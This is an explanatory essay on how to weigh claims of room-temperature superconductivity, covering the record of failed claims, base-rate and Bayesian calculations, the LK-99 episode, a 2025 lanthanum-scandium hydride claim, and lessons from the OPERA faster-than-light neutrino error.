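Chu was using the term "unidentified superconducting object" (USO) by February 1994, but he may have picked it up from Koichi Kitazawa of the University of Tokyo. The chemist Robert Cava credited Kitazawa with the name in a 1997 lecture, quoted in *Is it an Unidentified Superconducting Object (USO)?* Cava explained that the name is a pun, because "USO" resembles "UFO" and *uso* is Japanese for a lie.

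Unidentified superconducting objects (USOs) have kept appearing since the first excitement over cuprates. After LK-99, the physicist Inna Vishik told a public audience that they "show up pretty regularly every couple of years or so", UC Davis reported.

### The list of claims

*Room-Temperature Superconductivity* (Mourachkine, 2004) counted more than 20 papers reporting evidence of superconductivity near or above room temperature. Mourachkine wrote the book to show that such a material was possible, and he had "no doubts" that the critical temperature would pass 300 K by 2011. He thought some of the reported samples might contain a real but unidentified superconductor, but he acknowledged that most researchers rejected the results because other laboratories could not reproduce them. He repeated the count in *Route to Room-Temperature Superconductivity from a Practical Point of View* (Mourachkine,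 2007).

The table lists the better-known claims. They are for ambient pressure unless it gives another condition.

| Year | Material | Claimed Tc | Evidence offered | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | Various cuprate mixtures | above 200 K | Brief signs in one or two samples | Faded, or did not appear in matching samples |
| 1990 onwards | Silver-lead oxide mixed with copper oxide | 178–356 K | Zero-resistance readings; weak diamagnetism in several samples | Unconfirmed |
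| 1993, 1997 | Ultrathin films of BSCCO, a bismuth-based cuprate | about room temperature | Resistivity far below that of copper | Unconfirmed |
| 2000 | Surface of oxygen-doped diamond, in a vacuum | room temperature | Behaviour of electrons drawn from the diamond | Unconfirmed |
| 2003, 2007 | Palladium hydride | up to 260 K | A transition that moved higher with more hydrogen | No other group corroborated it |
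| 2012 | Graphite powder treated with water | 300 K or more | Magnetic signals | No clear Meissner effect or zero resistance |
| 2018 | Silver particles in gold | 298 K | Zero-resistance readings; diamagnetism in some samples | Others saw the resistance drop, but nobody established superconductivity |
| 2020 | Carbonaceous sulphur hydride (Ranga Dias's team), 267 GPa | 288 K | Electrical and magnetic data | *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022 |
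| 2020 onwards | Niobium sheet with a regular pattern of holes | 290 K | Zero-resistance readings in 7 of 18 samples; weak magnetic signals | Unconfirmed |
| 2023 | Nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride (Dias's team), 1 GPa | 294 K | Electrical and magnetic data | Early replications failed; *Nature* retracted the paper |
| 2023 | LK-99 | 400 K | Resistance drop, diamagnetism, half-levitation | Laboratories found no superconductivity and traced the main electrical signs to copper sulphide |
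| 2023 | Graphite with parallel line defects | room temperature | Electrical and magnetic data | Unconfirmed |

The gold-silver claim shows why a replication has to reproduce superconductivity and not just a zero-resistance reading. Yuan and colleagues note that other research groups also saw the resistance of this material fall to zero, but they suspect that those groups reproduced a false zero. The niobium sheets raise a similar concern. A success rate of 7 in 18 is high, but all the samples came from the same researcher's work, and a fault in the method could recur as reliably as a real effect.

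Most of these claims faded without anyone finding out what had gone wrong. LK-99 is unusual because so many laboratories kept working on it until they had explained the error.

### What 25 failures imply

Mourachkine's count and the later claims in the table total at least 25, and none has been confirmed. The base rate is therefore zero, but the next claim should still be given a probability above zero, because a short run of failures cannot show that success is impossible. No experiment could change the mind of someone who started with a probability of exactly zero.

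Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way round this problem. If *s* of *n* past claims succeeded, the estimated probability that the next one will succeed is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (25 + 2) = 1/27, or about 3.7%.

The formula follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before looking at the record. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

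The Jeffreys prior adds only half of each:

(*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) = 0.5/26, or about 1.9%.

This version gives more initial weight to success rates near 0% or 100%. That arguably suits physics, where a whole type of claim may rest on a mistake.

The "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate after 25 straight failures. If each claim has a probability *p* of being true, the chance that all 25 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁵. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* = 11.3%, which the rule approximates as 3/*n*, or 12% for 25 claims. This figure is a 95% upper bound, not an estimate of the likely success rate.

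All three calculations assume that the claims are independent and equally likely to be true, but the claims are not fully independent. Two of the hydrides came from Dias's team, and one researcher pursued the silver-lead oxide for more than two decades. If the 25 claims amount to 12 separate attempts, Laplace's rule gives 1/14, or 7.1%, and the Jeffreys version gives 3.8%.

The calculations also count every unconfirmed claim as false. If one of the 25 was a real superconductor that nobody managed to make again, the Laplace estimate doubles to 2/27, or 7.4%.

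The estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the record contains no successes. Laplace's rule gives the first claim, with no earlier ones on record, a 50% chance of being true, which few physicists would have granted. Two reasonable starting assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of about two, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "a few per cent".

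The list is incomplete. Luo's count runs to dozens, and many of the experimenters in Physics Today's account may never have published what they saw. But the missing entries are almost all failures, because a confirmed room-temperature superconductor would be one of the best-known materials in the world and nobody is likely to have left one out. A fuller list would therefore lower the estimate. With 50 failures, Laplace's rule gives 1.9% and the Jeffreys version 1.0%.

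The count of past claims should stop short of including every passing oddity in a laboratory notebook. A team that publishes has usually measured its sample more than once and convinced itself that the effect is real. Including the oddities would give a lower base rate that is less useful for judging published claims.

### The reports that raised the record

The claim that LK-99 superconducts at room temperature was also a claim to have beaten the record for superconducting temperature, and some claims of that kind have been true. Three discoveries raised the overall record by a large margin: the cuprates from 1986, hydrogen sulphide in 2015 and lanthanum decahydride in 2019. Magnesium diboride, which researchers found in January 2001 to superconduct at 39 K, is often listed with them, but Mourachkine makes clear that it held the ambient-pressure record only among materials other than the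 cuprates, which already superconducted at far higher temperatures.

These four reports are on the list only because they succeeded, so their 100% success rate is meaningless. A fairer class includes the 25 failures as well, which makes 4 successes in 29. Laplace's rule then puts the chance that the next such claim is true at 5/31, or 16%.

The estimate has risen from about 4% to 16%, although no one has learned anything new about the claim itself. This is the reference-class problem. Any claim belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and arithmetic cannot determine which one to use. The choice has to be based on what makes claims of this sort true or false.

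Cava's lecture offers one way to judge such claims. He had tried to keep track of which reports of new superconductors were later confirmed, and he observed that all of these "did conform to some minimum standard of reproducibility and data quality". He attributed the false reports mainly to measurement errors by inexperienced investigators, which he thought had become less common, and to traces of already known superconductors, which misled even experienced investigators. Niobium nitride, for example, often formed by accident in samples of niobium oxides.

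Contamination by a known superconductor cannot explain a false claim of superconductivity at room temperature and ambient pressure, because no known material superconducts under those conditions. The signal must come from something that is not superconducting, as it did with copper sulphide.

Cava's observation is more useful for rejecting claims than for accepting them. If every true report met the standard, a report that falls short is probably false. But false reports can meet it too, and the probability that a good-quality report is true depends on how many did. Suppose the four successes above all met the standard. Half of the good-quality reports would then be true if four false reports also met it, but only a quarter if twelve did. Cava did not count the false reports that met the standard. He also judged the reports after their outcomes were known, and in the quoted passage he does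 not specify exactly where the minimum lies. He wished that the field had set up a commission early on to define one.

The evidence for LK-99 fell short by any reasonable standard, because the magnetic data were inconsistent and the resistance graphs were coarse. The Dias hydrides are a harder case, since the papers passed review at *Nature*, which retracted them only after other physicists had examined the underlying data.

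### Why a first success looks like a failure

One objection to relying on past claims is that the first success in any field has no precedent. In 1985, a list of claims of superconductivity above 30 K would have contained no successes, and a forecaster relying on it would have doubted Bednorz and Müller. Cava raised the same worry when he asked how a report of superconductivity at 130 K in a ceramic would have looked to rational people two decades earlier, if it had come out of nowhere.

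This is a good reason not to set the probability at zero, and neither Laplace's rule nor the Jeffreys version does so. But it does not justify raising the probability of any particular claim, because the 25 failures also lacked precedent.

The real discoveries were a little less abrupt than Cava's imaginary one. Pickett (2023), in *Room Temperature Superconductivity*, describes how the record transition temperature rose slowly from 4 K in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, about 3 K per decade, and then levelled off. The first cuprate exceeded that record by about 30%. Hydrogen sulphide then exceeded the best cuprate under pressure by 24%, and lanthanum decahydride exceeded hydrogen sulphide by 23%.

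The main exception is the jump from 30 K to 93 K, which roughly tripled the record temperature in about a year. LK-99 would also have tripled the record for ambient pressure, so the size of the jump was not enough reason to reject the claim. But the 93 K material was closely related to a known superconductor, while the lead apatite in LK-99 was not.

### The lanthanum-scandium hydride

The choice of reference class matters most for the October 2025 claim by Song and colleagues of superconductivity at up to 298 K in a lanthanum-scandium hydride near 260 GPa. If we class it with other room-temperature claims, its initial probability of being true is a few per cent. But it also belongs with claims about hydrogen-rich compounds under enormous pressure, which have turned out to be true much more often.

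One reason is that theorists have become good at predicting superconducting hydrides. Pickett describes hydrides of sulphur, lanthanum and yttrium that theorists designed on computers. Experimenters then made them and found critical temperatures between 200 and 260 K. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24*, add calcium hydride, which theorists predicted in 2012 and two independent teams made a decade later.

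The new compound also began as a prediction. *Predicted hot superconductivity in LaSc2H24 under pressure* appeared in 2024 and reported calculated critical temperatures of up to 331 K at 250 GPa. Predicting a result in advance gives some protection against a common error, in which researchers measure many materials and build a theory around whichever one behaves oddly. The protection is only partial here because Song and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the prediction, compare their result with a lower figure from the same work, 296 K at 250 GPa. Since the theory yields both figures, it would have fitted a fairly wide range of measurements.

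According to *Stability and Superconductivity of Ternary Polyhydrides*, a review of work from 2020 to 2025, theorists predicted that adding another metal to a known hydride would raise its critical temperature. The systems it names are lanthanum with yttrium, lanthanum with cerium, and calcium with magnesium. In experiments, the disordered versions of these compounds, in which the two metals are scattered at random over the same sites, never clearly beat the best single-metal hydride.

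A rough count for each class gives very different starting points:

| Reference class | Confirmed | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims near or above room temperature | 0 of 25 | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| The same claims plus the four successful reports | 4 of 29 | 16% | 15% |
| Prominent hydride claims above 200 K under pressure | 4 of 6 | 63% | 64% |
| Hydrides predicted first and then reported | 4 of 4 | 83% | 90% |
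| Predicted gains from adding a second metal | 0 of 3 | 20% | 13% |

The third class counts the hydrides of sulphur, calcium, lanthanum and yttrium as successes and the two retracted Dias materials as failures. With so few cases, one more failure would change the figure a good deal. The figure for the fourth class is too favourable because it leaves out predicted compounds that experimenters tried and failed to make. Such failures rarely reach a journal.

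Whether the compound belongs to the last class depends on its crystal structure. Song and colleagues argue that lanthanum and scandium atoms differ too much in size to swap places, so each metal takes its own sites and the hydrogen forms new kinds of cage around them. If so, the compound is not one of the disordered mixtures that disappointed. But hydrogen scatters X-rays too weakly for them to show more than the positions of the metals. The team inferred the hydrogen content from the volume of the crystal, which gave 24.3 hydrogen atoms per formula unit at 254 GPa, compared with an ideal 24. Sven Friedemann, the outside expert from Bristol, found this part of the evidence incomplete.

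### What the thirteen runs add

Song's team bases its claim on thirteen experimental runs. In four representative ones, the resistance began to fall steeply at 283, 295, 295 and 298 K, and in two of these it reached zero within the instrument's limits. At 219 GPa, a magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature from 296 K to 285 K, and three other sets of measurements showed similar shifts. The team also made ordinary lanthanum hydride with the same equipment and measured a transition at 248 K, close to the accepted value.

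Thirteen runs in one laboratory show that the effect recurs under that team's methods, but they don't count as thirteen replications, because any mistake built into those methods would recur as well. The number of failures also matters, and Guangtao Liu, one of the team's leaders, told Physics World that most of the experiments failed. Three runs below 200 GPa gave transitions near 250 K, which could have come from ordinary lanthanum hydride, and about ten more attempts between 200 and 250 GPa did no better.

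Failure is normal in this kind of work. Yuan and colleagues cite an overall success rate of about 25% in some 300 attempts to make other hydrides. A compound that forms only occasionally is hard to tell apart from a fault that occurs only occasionally, because both produce a few striking curves among many disappointing ones.

Yuan and colleagues challenged the claim in November 2026 as part of their wider case against the hydrides. They noted that the resistance of the lanthanum-scandium samples above the transition ranged from 0.05 to 200 ohms. Differences in size cannot account for a factor of 4,000, so they inferred that the samples contained insulating material, which their false-zero mechanism requires. One of the lanthanum-scandium team's curves, measured at 195 GPa, also shows negative resistance between 230 and 277 K, the same impossible result that first made the Beijing group suspicious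 of its own samples.

Song and colleagues blame a circuit problem, probably caused by the compound starting to break down at that pressure. They also checked that all four contacts still conducted, to rule out a false zero of the kind the physicist Jorge Hirsch simulated in 2023. That check counts in their favour, but measuring each stretch between neighbouring contacts, as the Beijing group did, would be more convincing.

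### Are the earlier hydrides real?

If Yuan and colleagues are right about hydrides in general, the encouraging reference classes are no longer encouraging, because the claims counted as successes were wrong. New evidence on lanthanum hydride makes it less likely that they are right. In *Synthesis and stability of high-Tc LaH10±δ films at high pressures*, Cross, Thomas and colleagues (2026), a largely British team, made the compound by a new route, depositing a thin lanthanum film directly on the diamond and heating it with a laser next to a hydrogen-rich powder. Their best sample had a Tc of 247 K at 176 GPa.

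The team then mapped the sample with an X-ray beam less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The superconducting compound formed a continuous area touching all five electrodes, and the resistance fell to zero whichever electrodes the team used. An isolated voltage contact would not easily explain this, because a contact cut off by an insulator should block the current when used as a current lead. Just below the transition, the measurement noise was less than a hundredth of the resistance of very pure copper with the same dimensions. A magnetic field of 14 tesla lowered the transition temperature by about 15 K, a rate similar to that in the lanthanum-scandium samples.

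Cross and colleagues also addressed a puzzle that the critics had cited. An earlier nuclear magnetic resonance study found that lanthanum hydride lost most of its hydrogen within weeks, yet Yuan and colleagues note that samples with very different hydrogen contents showed nearly identical transitions, at about 80 K. Cross's films kept their structure and high Tc for about 300 days. The team points out that the earlier researchers had not used X-rays to check that they started with the right compound.

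This work strengthens the case for the confirmed hydrides as a class. Its measurements are electrical, so they do not show a Meissner effect, and they provide no direct evidence about scandium.

### Where the 298 K claim stands

As of early December 2026, no one has published a replication or refutation of the lanthanum-scandium claim, which Yuan and colleagues were still citing as a preprint in November. The nearest thing to outside support is an earlier study by Semenok, Troyan and colleagues (2024). *Ternary superhydrides under pressure of Anderson's theorem* examined a hydride with equal parts of lanthanum and scandium. Song's team cites a resistance drop at 274 K from that study but regards the hydride as a different compound with a different X-ray pattern.

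The title of the paper by Wang and colleagues describes the material as a room-temperature superconductor, but the paper is not a second confirmation. Two of its five authors, Hanyu Liu and Yanming Ma, also signed the original claim, and it contains calculations of why the compound should superconduct but no new measurements.

A starting probability of around one half is easier to defend for this claim than 4% or 90%. It shares the features that probably made the confirmed hydrides succeed: theorists predicted it, the experimenters used an established method, and it exceeds the previous record by only 19%. Most of the room-temperature failures were poorly characterised materials at ambient pressure with no comparable theory behind them. The poor record of two-metal hydrides, the negative resistance and the lack of outside replication count against the claim.

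LK-99 had none of those advantages in July 2023. It was a mixture at ambient pressure, no accepted theory predicted it, and no related material had been confirmed as a superconductor, so it belonged in the class of claims with no successes in 25.

Several experiments could settle the newer claim without another argument about which past claims to compare it with. Replacing the hydrogen with deuterium, its heavier form, should lower the critical temperature if the standard theory applies. Other researchers have already used quantum sensors built into the diamond to detect the Meissner effect in a cerium hydride at up to about 140 GPa. Song and colleagues hope the method will be extended beyond 200 GPa, where it could test their material.

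## How far a striking result should move a sceptical prior

Judging by the record of earlier claims, a report of superconductivity at room temperature and ambient pressure starts with a few per cent chance of being correct. That probability should change as the team shows a graph, somebody posts a video, and other laboratories begin to report results. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of each change.

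### Bayes' rule with odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% means 2 chances against 98, or odds of 1:49. Updating on a piece of evidence then takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

where the likelihood ratio is

*P*(evidence, if the claim is true) / *P*(evidence, if the claim is false).

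To turn odds of *a*:*b* back into a probability, divide *a* by *a* + *b*.

A sharp drop in resistance supports a claim of superconductivity only to the extent that a superconductor is more likely to show it than an ordinary material. If an ordinary material would show the same drop half as often, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a claim that started at 2% probability rises to about 4%. People often count the drop as strong support because they consider only whether a superconductor would show it.

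### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, mostly while discussing levitation, alien visitors and other paranormal claims. Stated precisely, it means that the likelihood ratio a claim needs is the odds we want to reach divided by the odds we started with. Being 95% sure means reaching odds of 19:1, and the lower the starting odds, the larger the ratio needed to get there.

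| Starting probability | Starting odds | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 19 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 171 |
| 2% | 1:49 | 931 |
| One in a million | 1:999,999 | about 19 million |

Evidence with a ratio of 19 would take an even bet to 95%, but a 2% claim only to 28%.

The idea is much older than Sagan. In his 1748 essay on miracles, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined someone reporting that a dead man had come back to life. Hume asked whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the event had happened. He would believe the report only if its being false would be a greater miracle than the event. Bayes' rule gives the same test. If a witness would certainly report a real miracle, the odds favour the miracle only when a false report is less probable than the miracle itself.

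In 1812 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the example of an urn holding a million balls, all but one of them white. Suppose, for illustration, that a witness gets the colour wrong once in a thousand draws and now reports the black ball. The likelihood ratio is 999, but the starting odds were 1:999,999, so the probability that the ball was black is only about one in a thousand.

A common objection is that we believe a newspaper when it prints the winning lottery number, although that number had a chance of one in millions. We can believe it because a misprint could produce any of millions of wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to produce that particular one. A false report of superconductivity is much more likely, because several common faults all lead to a reading of zero resistance, which is also the reading the team hopes to see.

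Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming (2016) argues in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that this has let people use the maxim against anything outside the mainstream. Deming's example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact cooled the Earth 12,900 years ago. Two critics called it an extraordinary claim, though its supporters could point to glass spherules, iridium and traces of widespread fires in the sediment. Sagan himself wanted scientists to pursue extraordinary ideas and insisted only that the burden of proof lay with their proponents.

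This is a fair complaint about how people use the maxim. Anyone who calls a claim extraordinary should be ready to give a rough prior and a reason for it. The odds form also answers Deming's objection that science does not have two kinds of evidence, because the same rule applies to every claim and only the starting odds differ.

Deming's definition of an extraordinary claim is too narrow. Drawing on Hume, he calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict it exactly. A report of cold fusion would qualify only if many earlier experiments, identical in every respect, had failed. If even one condition had changed, he would count the evidence as "one-to-zero" in favour. By that standard LK-99 was an ordinary claim on 22 July 2023, because no other laboratory had yet tested the compound. But some 25 earlier reports of room-temperature superconductors had come to nothing.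 Those reports were about other materials, but they still show how often such reports are right, because the same sorts of contacts, magnetometers and impure samples can mislead a team whatever the compound.

### The LK-99 evidence in numbers

The following calculation starts from a prior of 2% and updates it on the evidence from the first days of the LK-99 affair. The likelihood ratios are illustrative rather than measured, and another person could reasonably choose others.

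| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1:49 | 2% |
| Resistance graph | 3 | 1:16 | 5.8% |
| Half-levitation video | 1.5 | 1:11 | 8.4% |
| Griffin's flat-band calculation | 1.2 | 1:9 | 9.9% |
| Missing tests | 0.5 | 1:18 | 5.2% |
| First failed replication | 0.3 | 1:60 | 1.6% |
| Second failed replication | 0.3 | 1:202 | 0.5% |

A ratio of 3 for the graph means a team with a real superconductor would be three times as likely to publish such a graph as a team that was mistaken. The video has a lower ratio because ordinary magnetism can also tip up a flake, and the calculation's ratio is lower still because many materials that do not superconduct at room temperature have similar bands. The missing tests count against the claim because a team with a robust superconductor could have measured the jump in specific heat or shown a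 sample locked in place above a magnet.

A failed replication gets a ratio of 0.3 instead of zero because a real but difficult recipe might also fail in another laboratory. The second failure may deserve less weight than the first, since an incomplete recipe that caused one would probably cause the other. Giving the second failure a ratio of 0.6 would leave the claim's probability at 1% instead of 0.5%.

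The ratio of 3 may also be too high because it counts the graph twice. Most of the failed claims behind the 2% figure came with an impressive resistance graph, so that figure already takes such a graph into account. The LK-99 graph should raise the probability only if it was better than those earlier graphs, and it was not obviously better. With a ratio of 1 for the graph, the evidence available before any replication lowers the probability slightly, from 2% to 1.8%.

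Raising the odds on LK-99 from 1:49 to 40:60 takes evidence that multiplies them by about 33, but the first four pieces of evidence together multiply them by only 2.7. To justify giving LK-99 a 40% chance before the replications, someone would have to start from a much higher prior or explain why mistaken teams so rarely produce data like these.

### The limit on what one experiment can show

A result that looks strong enough to provide a likelihood ratio of 33, or of a million, seldom does so on its own, because the experiment might contain an error that nobody has thought of.

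Let *e* be the probability that, if the claim is false, an unforeseen error will produce the same data anyway. The bottom half of the likelihood ratio is then at least *e*. The top half is a probability, so it is at most 1. Therefore

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/*e*.

If *e* is 5%, the ratio cannot exceed 20, and a claim that starts at 2% cannot rise above 29%, however clean the data look. It can pass 50% only if *e* is below 1 in 49, or about 2%. This is Hume's condition again, applied to an unnoticed fault instead of a deceived witness.

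Taking more readings with the same apparatus does not raise the limit, because a loose contact affects the thousandth reading as much as the first. A second laboratory can raise it. If its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, and it also has a 5% chance of a false positive, the two ratios multiply to 400 and the probability reaches 89%. If instead the second laboratory has a 50% chance of repeating the first laboratory's mistake whenever the first is wrong, its result has a ratio of only 2 and the probability reaches 45%. If it would always repeat the mistake, the probability stays at 29%.

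A replication is therefore stronger evidence when it uses a different recipe, different contacts and a different kind of measurement. A team can also weaken its evidence by choosing which samples to report. The Beijing group that studied false zeros saw them in 3% of its samples. At that rate, a team that makes 30 samples has a 60% chance of seeing at least one false zero. If it publishes only the best curve, the relevant *e* is 60%, and the ratio is at most about 1.7.

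### Faster-than-light neutrinos

A result announced in September 2011 shows how an unforeseen error can undermine a seemingly overwhelming measurement. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam made at CERN about 730 km away. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. They used 16,111 neutrino events, measured the distance to within 20 cm, and had the Swiss and German metrology institutes check the link between the clocks at the two ends.

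The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations (6σ) from zero. If the uncertainties followed a normal distribution, chance would produce a deviation at least that large about once in a billion experiments. Taken at face value, that allows a likelihood ratio of up to a billion. At that ratio, even a physicist who had given faster-than-light neutrinos a one-in-a-million chance should have become 99.9% sure of them. But if an unforeseen error had a 5% chance of producing the same result, that physicist should have raised the chance only to one in 50,000.

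The general success of relativity was one good reason for a low prior. Another was that neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion, while OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed it by about 25 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had much lower energies, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other.

Adam and colleagues declined to offer a theoretical interpretation and asked other physicists to look for a mistake. In the autumn they repeated the measurement with a beam of very short pulses. Twenty neutrinos arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds. This ruled out an error in how they had matched neutrinos to the long pulses of the original beam. But the rerun used the same timing system, so a fault there would produce the same result again.

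The fault was in the timing system. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried a time signal from the surface to the detector's master clock. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006, confirmed it in 2007 and allowed an error of 1 nanosecond. From about August 2008, a badly connected cable added about 73 nanoseconds to that delay. A second fault, a clock running slightly fast, shifted the result in the opposite direction. In the corrected version of the paper, the neutrinos arrive 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

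The first outside check came from ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, ICARUS had measured seven neutrinos, all consistent with the speed of light. Those seven were stronger evidence than OPERA's thousands, which had all been timed through the same faulty connection. In June 2012 CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, presented agreeing results from four experiments, including OPERA itself, and said of the outcome, "it is what we all expected deep down".

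### Different thresholds for different discoveries

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at 5σ, when chance alone would produce so large an effect less than about three times in ten million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes this threshold as based on experience, not derived from first principles. Physicists who search thousands of graphs will find some large fluctuations by chance. The review quotes an older warning that "a little enthusiasm" is all it takes to turn a 2σ or 3σ fluctuation into a claim of 4σ or 5σ.

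Using a single threshold for every claim ignores how plausible each claim was to begin with. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that this violates the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), the particle physicist Louis Lyons proposed a graded set of thresholds to start a discussion. He suggested 3σ for single top quark production, which the standard theory already predicted; 5σ for the Higgs boson; and more than 8σ for faster-than-light neutrinos.

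Lyons based these numbers on more than how surprising each discovery would be. He suggested 7σ for gravitational waves, even though physicists expected them to exist, because a search can look for so many kinds of signal at so many times that a chance match is likely. He also considered how much a discovery would matter and how much each experiment could be affected by systematic errors, which are hard-to-estimate errors in the apparatus or the analysis.

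A higher threshold gives limited protection against systematic errors. Lyons shows that if an experiment's uncertainty comes mainly from such errors and the team has underestimated them by a factor of two, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and the probability of getting it by chance is 20,000 times higher. He passes on a useful check from his colleague Bob Cousins, which is to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to reduce a result to 5σ and ask whether that is plausible. For OPERA's first result, the systematic uncertainty would have had to rise from 7.4 to about 10 nanoseconds, an increase of only a third, and the loose cable caused an error of 73 nanoseconds.

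A high number of sigmas also doesn't guarantee that the likelihood ratio favours the claim. Lyons gives an example in which a detector should record 10 events by chance if there is no new particle, and 100 if there is one. It records 31, which is more than 5σ above 10 and would count as a discovery under the usual rule. But 31 is even less likely if 100 events are expected, and the likelihood ratio favours "no new particle" by about 100 million to one. Similarly, a weak diamagnetic signal in a supposed superconductor may be far too large to be noise and still far too small for the claim.

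### How often careful measurements disagree

The 5% chance of unforeseen error was an assumption, but a very large survey of measurements suggests that it is not absurdly high. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

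*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their reported uncertainties. If those uncertainties were accurate and normally distributed, *z* would exceed 5 in fewer than one pair in a million, but the actual rates were far higher.

| Measurements | Pairs that differ by more than 5 standard uncertainties |
|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 0.00006% |
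| Medical research | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% |

Old or careless work does not explain these figures. Leaving out results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields, and the best-known constants did worse than ordinary particle data. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50σ from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the cause to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. Physicists at CERN's LEP collider took several years to discover that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was affecting their measurements.

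Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart. This suggests that shared methods or expectations pull the results together, so two laboratories that agree may be less independent than they look. Special care can help, as extreme disagreements were much rarer when six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length. But the same six did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

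Bailey's percentages count disagreements about quantities that at least five groups had thought worth measuring, so they estimate *e* for a superconductivity claim only indirectly. A disagreement also doesn't show which of the two results is wrong. A claim about a new material could be less reliable than these measurements, because the team is working with an unfamiliar sample and may have stopped looking for faults once it had an exciting result. A 5% chance of unforeseen error is, if anything, too low for a first report.

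### "Fraud or superconductor"

During the excitement over LK-99, some people argued that one of its graphs could not be the result of an honest mistake. The graph plotted voltage against current and showed a sudden jump, which the Korean team had interpreted as the breakdown of superconductivity. Danielle Fong, an energy-technology entrepreneur, wrote of the graph on 30 July that "you either faked it, or really found something".

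Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for promoting Bayesian reasoning, tried to work out how much weight such evidence deserved. In *My current LK99 questions*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he described starting an explicit calculation and giving up because he was too unsure of the most important quantities. He then asked specialists for help with them. He mainly asked how someone who believed LK-99 was not a superconductor would explain the graph, and how likely that explanation would have seemed beforehand. He also asked whether the graph looked as it should if the material did superconduct.

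How far the graph should move a sceptic depends heavily on how often honest error produces such graphs. Saying that the result must be either fraud or a superconductor assumes that honest error never does. On that assumption, if a mistaken team had a 1% chance of faking the graph, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 100, and a claim with a 2% prior probability would rise to 67%. If honest error produced such graphs about a third as often as real superconductors did, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise only to 6%.

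Two people with doctorates in experimental condensed-matter physics rejected the dichotomy. One replied that "electrical leads can explain almost arbitrary phenomena" and suggested that the voltage contacts might have failed to conduct at low voltage. The other explained that a jump in voltage does not imply superconductivity, because a large current heats the sample and can abruptly change the resistance of the contacts. Neither identified the actual cause, but the second had mentioned the heating that the Houston group later measured.

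A self-described educated amateur argued that a loose contact might produce one odd curve, but the LK-99 papers showed several, and the current at which the voltage jumped fell steadily as the temperature rose, as it would in a superconductor. Random faults should not produce such an orderly pattern. This was a good argument, but the commenter overlooked that one ordinary cause could produce the whole pattern. A warmer sample needs less heating to reach the transition in copper sulphide, so the voltage jumps at a lower current.

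Yudkowsky asked how surprising the flat bands in Griffin's calculation would be if the material were not a superconductor. Someone with a doctorate in condensed-matter simulation thought the calculation was very weak evidence in favour of superconductivity, because similar results appear in many materials that superconduct only near 20 K and in some where another effect suppresses superconductivity altogether. A materials chemist guessed that about 1% of the sample was an unknown second substance with strange properties, and proposed varying the composition to find it. The guess was close to the truth, since the sample did contain a second substance, copper sulphide, though its share varied widely and could be much higher than 1%.

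The data also influenced the experts. The first physicist later added that one magnetic graph looked "pretty impossible without superconductivity" and, if correct, implied that at least 20% of the sample was superconducting. In the same reply, the physicist acknowledged that a calibration error could explain the graph without fraud. This qualification was important because the graph was one of those with impossibly large values.

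### Should the calculation start from a base rate?

Yudkowsky deliberately did not name a prior. He thought picking a starting number would not help at that stage, and that outsiders wrongly take priors to be the essence of Bayesian reasoning, which he sees mainly as "a coherence constraint on how your beliefs should look". He wanted a list of every surprising observation, each with the best explanations an honest believer and an honest doubter could offer. Readers could then look for places where either story became improbable or contradicted itself.

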